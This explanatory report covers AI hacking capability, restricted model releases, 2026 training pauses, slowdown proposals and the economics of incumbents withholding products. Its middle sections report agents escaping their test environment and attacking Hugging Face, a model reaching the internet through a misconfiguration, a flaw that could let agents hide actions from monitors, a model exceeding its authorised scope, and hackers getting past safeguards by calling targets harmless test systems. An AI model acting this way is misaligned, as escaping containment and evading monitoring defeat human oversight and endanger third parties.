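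Models can also be equal at one part of hacking and far apart at another. The July assessment tested whether models could write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. Kimi K3 might therefore be an adequate substitute for someone attacking a small, poorly protected company, but not for someone who needs a new way into Chrome.

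Substitutes for Mythos Preview in finding flaws may have existed before Anthropic withheld it. Epoch cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more guidance from its user. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than searching a large program for one, so this evidence does not show that the small models equal Mythos Preview. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, and that its main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

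Test conditions matter too. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. With the safeguards on, as they are for the public, the same models may refuse the task.

### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not one that people have downloaded. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders who relied on them lost access at the same time as everyone else.

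A hosted model's safeguards can also fail. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report that hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's company to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The hackers got past some safeguards by telling the models that the targets were harmless test systems. Anthropic could respond to such a case by closing accounts and changing its safeguards.

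Downloadable models also tend to have weaker safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July 2026 is the most useful guide to how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February. On simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November. A full run of the 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly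 $85 with either Opus model.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes a study that put GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind on offensive hacking tasks. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, though that estimate covers five subjects, not just hacking. AISI warned that its figure might not hold for Mythos Preview, because the open models it tested had caught up with closed models from before Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

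AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the lag by late November, but a rougher one is possible. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) implies that the weights were available by about early September, some five months after Anthropic's announcement. Lambert also describes a test in which Epoch used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is a serious exploit, but one success does not show that the two models are equal, and Lambert says he is not a security expert.

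| What the user wanted | First model that provided it | Wait after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted equal of the early Mythos Preview on AISI's attack | GPT-5.5, by 30 April | 23 days at most |
| Public, safeguarded model of the same class | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Hosted equal of the newer Mythos Preview on AISI's attack | Best closed model in the July count | About 15 weeks at most |
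| Downloadable model that could complete the attack at all | Kimi K3, 27 July | About 16 weeks |
| Downloadable model of the same class | Perhaps GLM-5.3 | About 5 months |

Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so its restriction delayed only hosted access. For the hacking ability that worried Anthropic, the delay was about three to fifteen weeks, depending on which version of Mythos Preview a rival had to match. The five months to GLM-5.3 better measure the time defenders had before attackers could run a similar model without monitoring.

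### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Epoch found that 21 large software producers publicly disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than in a typical month of 2025, and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on such searches, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. One partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

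Repairs came much more slowly. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reported on Anthropic's scan of more than a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic had told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws, and they had repaired 97, or about 6%. Many of the reports were recent, so the share probably rose later, but Anthropic agreed that checking and repairing flaws was now the bottleneck. Commey argues more generally that selected defenders gain a head start only if they install their repairs before attackers get a substitute and before the public release.

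In October, Microsoft issued its largest software update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of which people had apparently found with Claude, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*.

After defenders had had more than six months of early access, PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, still had two critical flaws. Researchers found them with AI models from OpenAI and Google, and on 20 October PHP's maintainers announced that they would repair them the next day. Details leaked before the repair was ready, some governments took their websites offline, and the internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempted attacks. According to TheZvi, in *The Hackening*, Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the problem since 17 October.

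Attackers can study a published repair to learn what flaw it fixes. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Organisations that install updates slowly are therefore in more danger after a repair is published than before, and finding thousands of flaws at once gives them thousands of updates to install.

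None of this shows how many attacks the restriction prevented. Lambert argued in early October that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine", because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 appeared. At the end of October he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months looking for vulnerabilities and fixing them, so a calm September is limited evidence about what would have happened in April.

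### Marketing and small defenders

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, criticised restricted releases of this kind as "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured*. The restriction brought Anthropic publicity and introduced many large companies to an expensive product. But Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else, and independent tests confirmed that the model was a large advance in writing exploits. OpenAI later restricted its own model's hacking abilities. The benefits to Anthropic do not show that its stated reason for the restriction was false.

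The exclusion of smaller defenders is a stronger objection. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted about 200, or at most one in a thousand. Those 200 were carefully chosen, since a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation also protects users who have no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital with its own unusual software got no such protection, though it could use weaker public models to look for flaws.

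Wider access would have helped some small defenders less than it seems. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Curl was already receiving twice as many security reports as a year earlier. Volunteers did much of the work on the PHP repair, according to Sundararajan in *Black October*, and the first version did not cover older releases that many websites still used. Projects like these had too few people to check reports and write repairs, and a model that found more flaws would have added to their work.

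## The training pauses and shelved release of 2026

Anthropic kept a finished model, Mythos Preview, from most customers. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work on unfinished models, and OpenAI shelved one it had planned to release in October. Rivals that kept working had a chance to catch up or move ahead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Developers train a large model in two main stages: *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text, and *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Many of these tasks now let the model run programs and use other computers, so it can do damage before its release. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

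OpenAI responded to the July attack by immediately stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. Other pauses followed:

| Period in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least 10 days |
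| Summer, announced 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests, and reinforcement learning in riskier environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced the August pauses on the 18th. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company used a two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic described its own summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

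The September pause covered more work but was shorter. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and the agents found unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet. The company fixed these and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Those repairs are evidence that the pause was useful, but they don't show that OpenAI had found every weakness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other flaws during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

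OpenAI kept releasing models during its September pause, so the pause was not apparent from its release dates. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as its best public model, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price.

No incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay. In an essay of 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the passage, in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

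The company added two other limits. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would not use that model for research on more capable successors, although safety research could go ahead. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the original start date or the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. The blogger accepted that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the schedule had probably changed in some way. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its newest products were already on sale when it announced the hold.

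### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Reuters summarised the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

That fault is a product defect as well as a safety risk. A company that lets an agent repair one database does not want it to change another, even if the change is harmless. OpenAI therefore had both a commercial and a safety reason to hold the model back, which makes the case a less clear example of restraint than it would be if GPT-6.1 Astra had worked as intended.

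OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The shelved model had been due out in October, so if GPT-6.2 Astra is an adequate substitute, OpenAI's decision made its customers wait 17 to 47 days, depending on the planned release day.

It is probably an adequate substitute for most office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's figures, and the comparison is with the older public model, not with GPT-6.1 Astra. They also don't show whether OpenAI fixed the fault that stopped the October release.

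OpenAI rated the new model "critical" for hacking and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had given OpenAI time to work on safeguards and model behaviour, but it had not kept more powerful models off the market for long.

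### What other developers released

While OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work, other developers kept releasing models, and so did they:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta | Muse Glimmer, with open weights |
| 12 August | xAI | Grok 4.6 |
| 21 August | DeepSeek | Experimental version of V4 Flash |
| September | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with open weights |
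| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

Google was the most active rival that autumn. It announced Argon while OpenAI's September pause was still in force and followed it with four more models. The last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, came out a day after GPT-6.2 Astra. Google claimed that Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is a hostile account of Amodei's proposals and a weak source for Google's plans.

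In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed releasing a version of Muse because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Chinese developers kept publishing model weights, but their models still trailed the best closed ones. Xiaomi reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That month, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. A downloadable model at the level of MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have been a poor replacement for a model meant to improve on GPT-6 Astra.

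It is unclear whether any rival matched GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI replaced it, because the shelved model has no public score. Claude Fable 5.2 is one candidate. On Agents' Last Exam, it scored 5.5 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, while GPT-6 Astra scored 5.2 points below, so Fable 5.2 was almost level with GPT-6 Astra. However, Fable 5.2's score covered 113 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra's covered 122, and other tests could rank the models differently. Neon is another candidate for programming, but it arrived too late to fill the gap.

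None of this shows that rivals rushed to exploit the pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the September pause began, which is too little time to train and test a model. Google's announcement came eight days later and must also have been prepared beforehand. The releases do show that customers had plenty of alternatives during a short pause at one company.

### The argument against stopping alone

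Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

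The reasoning is that less careful developers will continue when a careful one stops, so the technology will arrive at nearly the same time, but the careful developer will have less influence over it. That developer may no longer have the most advanced models to study, and its example carries less weight with rivals and governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described one way this influence works. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few candidates do this, he said, other companies become much more interested in those practices. He conceded that a company keeps some of this influence when it falls behind, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

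There is some evidence that holding back a model shrinks a developer's lead. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reported. He was defending his company's record, but his claim is consistent with how quickly GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview.

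Critics reply that every developer can use the same argument. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic to Google, and all of them to China. Each may be right that the others would continue, and they may all continue even if they would all prefer a general stop. Tech Trenches had earlier used the phrase "a pledge that never has to be kept" for a promise to slow down only if every rival did so. A condition based on a significant lead has a similar weakness. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer could seldom be sure it had such a lead.

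thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pressed a related point. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. If that is the decisive reason, he should favour a pause that included them. If he would oppose even that, his objection is not really about acting alone, and he should defend the belief that Anthropic can build advanced AI safely and would recognise if it could not. Amodei has promised to stop if he ever came to believe that safe development was impossible, but thezvi found no explanation of how he would know.

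Anthropic's delay in November weakens the strongest version of the argument against acting alone. The company postponed pretraining without waiting for rivals to agree, and it treated the loss of six weeks as bearable. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that pace, a year that included a complete six-week stop would still bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace. The argument is therefore much stronger against an indefinite stop than against a delay of a few weeks.

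Investors did not obviously punish the company either. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches noted that a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Proposals to slow down together

If acting alone is the problem, several developers could slow down at once. Employees argued for this in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to in his September essay. OpenAI was already discussing the idea by then. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Sam Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult.

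Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify them.

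He wanted researchers to have an extra year or two to work on understanding and controlling models before the models reached critical levels of ability. He was not asking companies to stop training. He thought the extra time would have been wasted in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but expected research to continue. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities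 from the public instead.

OpenAI's response supports Amodei's claim that one company's example can influence another. It is less clear how much access the evaluators got. thezvi wrote that neither company was giving evaluators everything "employee-like access" implied, because both had trade secrets to protect. Without such access, outsiders cannot check whether a company has delayed a training run, so limits on evaluators' access would weaken any agreement to slow down.

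In November, Amodei asked Congress to make any company that trains a model advancing the state of the art wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which is meant to give people time to study each model before it speeds up further development. Amodei also wanted the law to block training or release when a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

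A rule like this would avoid the main disadvantage of acting alone, since American rivals would have to wait as well. It would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if all progress stopped, but the loss would be smaller because companies could continue other research during the wait.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems could become relative to people, with the limits changing over time. Developers would also have to show that they had suitable safeguards before a system passed each new threshold of ability, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4*. OpenAI's proposal focuses on how capable a system may become, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly one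 system may help produce another.

### The White House accord

The US government had by then chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei said the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

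None of these promises limits how fast a company may train or release models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and that nobody could enforce it in court. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Chinese developers had made no promises. The accord is therefore not a common rule (a limit that binds every capable actor at once).

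### Those who reject slowing down

Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had already rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from decisions about AI. Amodei's support for restricting advanced chip sales to China made this criticism easier, since he was asking for cooperation from a country he also wanted to hold back.

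Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected to the power such laws would create. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei had said much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thought the leading firms would be able to write rules suited to companies with large legal departments and keep others out.

This last objection applies differently to each proposal. A waiting period for only the most advanced models would leave a small company free to build on older ones, and could help it catch up. Expensive audits for every developer would favour the incumbents. The Chinese and commercial critics have competing interests, but so do Anthropic and OpenAI, which were ahead when they asked everyone to slow down.

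### What a few months of releases can show

The events of 2026 are a poor test of unilateral restraint because no single leader stopped while everyone else carried on as before. The Hugging Face attack alarmed several companies at once, and Amodei urged all of them to act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic limited some of its training in the same summer as OpenAI, and Meta had delayed a model by September. Because these decisions had common causes, the wait for a better model cannot be attributed to any one of them.

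The companies also had business reasons to hold back. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui reported. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. These circumstances do not disprove the safety explanations, but they make it harder to predict whether either company would pause again under different business conditions.

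Most models released in October and November had probably been in development before the September pause, so their release dates are little evidence of how much the pause slowed development. OpenAI's 11-day pause may have delayed its later models by more than 11 days if staff needed time to restart their work, or by less if they used the pause for research they had already planned.

The evidence is better for the shelved release than for the training pauses, because the release had a planned month and a named successor. OpenAI held back a flagship model and replaced it within seven weeks of the earliest planned date, with no clear sign that a rival had overtaken it. This is evidence that a leader can delay a release briefly without losing its lead. It does not show what would happen if the delay lasted a year, which would give rivals time to train new models in response.

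Anthropic's pretraining delay may eventually provide a better measurement. If pretraining starts in January, the delay's effect should appear in the release date of the company's next model, and rivals will have known about the delay from the start. Measuring the effect will still require an independent record of when Anthropic would otherwise have begun.

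## Why incumbents hold back: economic theory and large samples

OpenAI and Anthropic had business reasons as well as safety reasons to hold back in 2026. Economists have studied the business reasons since the 1960s by comparing what a firm would earn with and without a new product. A firm that already sells a profitable product has less to gain from replacing it, but it may have more to lose if a rival replaces it first. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether releasing the product would keep rivals out.

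### The replacement effect

Suppose a company earns 10 a year from its existing product and would earn 12 a year from a new one that replaces it. It would gain only 2 a year by releasing the new product, while an outsider that captured the same market would gain the full 12. If the launch cost the equivalent of 5 a year, only the outsider would go ahead, even if both could make the product equally well. Google's search revenue and Kodak's film profits were existing earnings of this kind.

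Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made this argument about inventions that lower the cost of producing an existing good. Economists now call the argument the *replacement effect*. He compared a monopolist that invents for its own use with an outside inventor who charges royalties to many competing firms.

For example, suppose a good costs 10 per unit to make, and the number of units customers buy is 16 minus the price. The monopolist makes its largest profit, 9, by charging 13 and selling 3 units. Competing firms would charge 10, sell 6 units and make no profit. The table shows what an invention is worth to each inventor.

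| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's new profit | Monopolist's gain | Outside inventor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 49 | 40 | 49 |

If the cost falls to 8, the outside inventor can charge a royalty of at most 2 per unit, because firms would otherwise keep using the old method. If the cost falls to 2, the inventor's best royalty is 7, which lowers the price to 9 and raises sales to 7 units. The outsider gains more than the monopolist in both cases, but the ratio of their gains falls from about 1.7 to 1.2. Arrow proved that this ratio always falls as the invention gets better. The replacement effect therefore better explains why a firm ignores a modest improvement than why it ignores a revolutionary one.

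Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its own industry, so the monopolist faced no threat from a rival's invention. AT&T was close to this position while its ban on attachments lasted, but Google was not. Arrow said that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could challenge with innovations, was closer to competition for his purposes.

Arrow's result also applies less clearly to new products than to cheaper ways of making old ones. Gilbert's (2006) survey of this research, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that a monopolist may be able to sell the old and new products side by side and charge more to customers who value the new one, which an outsider with only the new product can't do. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a model in which a monopolist has a stronger incentive than a competitor to introduce a new product that is better than the old one. Arrow's conclusion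 is most reliable when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

### Moving first to keep a rival out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow in 1982 that an incumbent facing a possible entrant should compare releasing the new product first with letting the entrant release it, rather than comparing the new product with the old one. If the entrant will release the product anyway, the incumbent earns 12 a year alone by moving first or, say, 4 a year in a shared market by waiting. Moving first gains the incumbent 8 a year, while the entrant would gain only 4 by entering.

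This works because competition reduces total profit. The two firms would earn 8 together, compared with 12 for one firm alone. As long as one firm can earn more than two competing firms combined, the incumbent can afford to outspend the entrant. The advantage disappears if the new product makes the old one worthless, because the entrant would then also earn the full 12.

An incumbent that wins such a contest doesn't have to release anything. Norbäck and Persson (2020) cite Gilbert and Newbery for the idea of a "sleeping patent", which a firm obtains to deter entry and then leaves unused. American law allows this. According to Hovenkamp, in *The Emergence of Classical American Patent Law*, early American legislatures and courts treated patents as a way to get technology into use, and even granted them to promoters who promised to deploy existing inventions. From the 1830s, patents increasingly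 became ordinary property, and their owners could keep an invention off the market.

Gilbert's survey lists several assumptions behind Gilbert and Newbery's argument. The firm that spends most must be almost certain to win, the patent must exclude everyone else, and the entrant must have no other way into the market. The incumbent must also be unable to buy the rights from a successful entrant. Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if firms can sell patent rights, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race and the incumbent has no need to invent first.

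The need for exclusive rights matters most for the cases in this report. Suppose the incumbent has a permanent income of 10 a year and a finished product that would cost 30 to launch and raise that income to 12. If money earns 10% a year, the old income is worth 100 today and the new income is worth 120, or 90 after the launch cost. With no possible rival, the incumbent does better not to launch.

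If launching first would permanently exclude everyone else, even a weak threat from a rival can make launching better than holding back. The two choices are equally valuable when the rival has a constant release rate of 0.02 a year, which means an average wait of 50 years. Launching is better if the rate is any higher.

Now suppose the incumbent can't exclude anyone, and its income falls to 4 when the rival arrives, whether or not the incumbent has launched. Launching then earns it an extra 2 a year until the rival arrives, which is worth at most 20, less than the cost of 30. A faster rival makes launching less attractive, because the extra income ends sooner. The example leaves out any lasting benefit from being first, such as loyal customers, which could make launching worthwhile. But it shows why an incumbent might see a rival coming and still wait. Google had no patent or licence that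 would have kept OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT.

### When nobody knows who will finish first

Gilbert and Newbery thought their result would also hold if firms could not be sure of winning. Reinganum (1984) replied in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* with a model, based on her 1983 work, in which the incumbent invests less than the challenger and usually loses. Spending raises a firm's chance of discovery but doesn't guarantee it. Each firm has a constant success rate, as in the earlier calculations of expected delay.

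The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it earns money while the race continues. Suppose each firm succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, with the same 10% interest rate and ignoring research costs. The value of still being in the race is the firm's current yearly profit, plus 0.5 times the value of having won, plus 0.5 times the value of having lost, all divided by 1.1 (the interest rate plus the two success rates). The firm's gain from an immediate discovery is the value of having won minus the value of still being in the race.

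| Market after the discovery | Firm | Value after winning | Value after losing | Value while still racing | Gain from winning today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | Incumbent | 120 | 0 | 64 | 56 |
| Winner takes everything | Entrant | 120 | 0 | 55 | 65 |
| Entrant would share the market | Incumbent | 120 | 40 | 82 | 38 |
| Entrant would share the market | Entrant | 40 | 0 | 18 | 22 |

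If the new product makes the old one obsolete, the entrant gains more from success and should work harder. If the old product would survive as a competitor, the incumbent gains more, because success lets it avoid sharing the market. Uncertainty therefore restores the entrant's stronger incentive only when the new product is a large enough advance. For smaller advances, Gilbert reports examples in which the incumbent would spend more than twice as much as the entrant.

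*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that the results disagree because no firm can get ahead in a race with constant success rates, whereas in a race without uncertainty even a tiny lead can make the others give up. Most engineering is somewhere in between. Experience can change the result again. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's past research improves its chances. The leader may then cut its spending and rely on what it already knows, while a rival spends more to catch up.

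These models mostly explain who invests in developing a product, so they are less direct evidence about a company that has finished a product but declines to sell it. They also leave out harm to outsiders. Models of races in which every competitor shares the danger need different assumptions.

### A firm with more to lose

An incumbent may also hold back because a bad product would damage the rest of its business. If p is the chance of an embarrassing failure, G the gain from a successful release and L the loss from a failure, release is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L.

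Suppose a start-up and a large company each expect to gain 4 from a product with a 10% chance of failing. A failure would cost the start-up 5 and the large company 50:

- The start-up's expected result is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5, or a gain of 3.1.
- The large company's expected result is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50, or a loss of 1.4.

The large company would need a gain of about 5.6 to break even, ten times as much as the start-up. It could also break even by improving the product until the chance of failure fell to about 7%, while the start-up could tolerate 44%. Both firms in this example care only about money and agree about the risk, although an outsider might conclude that the large company cared more about safety.

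The calculation also shows how a company's standards can change quickly. If people get used to similar mistakes by other companies, and the large company would lose 20 instead of 50 from a failure, its expected result becomes a gain of 1.6, even though the product hasn't improved. Jaske (2023) models a related choice, in which an incumbent and a challenger decide when to adopt an innovation of uncertain quality. Moving early may bring an advantage, but a firm that waits can learn from the other's experience.

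Google's behaviour fits this account well. Jeff Dean cited the risk to its reputation, and the company announced Bard only after ChatGPT had made people familiar with chatbots' false answers. Meta is a counterexample, because it also had a large business to protect but left BlenderBot 3 online despite the chatbot's offensive replies. Perhaps Meta expected a smaller loss, since people did not rely on Facebook for correct answers the way they relied on Google's search engine. But anyone can explain any decision by adjusting the expected loss afterwards, so a few cases can't show how much reputation matters in general.

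### Why famous cases mislead

People are more likely to hear about restraint that failed than about restraint that worked. If a rival releases the product, journalists and historians look for the company that could have released it first. If nobody releases it, the product may survive only in a notebook, as Clarence Hickman's answering machine did for decades.

Suppose companies shelve 100 working products, and rivals soon release substitutes for 50 of them. If historians learn about 40 of those 50 but only 5 of the others, they will find that shelving succeeded in 5 of 45 known cases, or 11%, when the true rate was 50%. They could also make the opposite error, because stories about suppressed inventions can spread even when the inventions never worked.

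Checking famous cases more carefully can correct their history, but it can't add the cases that nobody wrote about. Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange (2017) describes a study of 77 well-known examples of disruptive innovation, Clayton Christensen's theory that established firms improve their products beyond what customers need and so leave room for a different kind of competitor. The researchers interviewed 82 experts, mostly academics, and used a structured survey to ask whether each case fitted the theory.

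A better sample includes every firm in an industry, whatever happened to it.

### Hard disk drives

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used such a sample to study why hard disk drive makers were slow to adopt new designs. The industry moved through five disk sizes, from 14 to 2.5 inches. An earlier draft with the same title, Igami (2013), describes the data, from an annual trade publication that covered 178 firms over 23 years. Only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did so adopted it about two years after the entrants.

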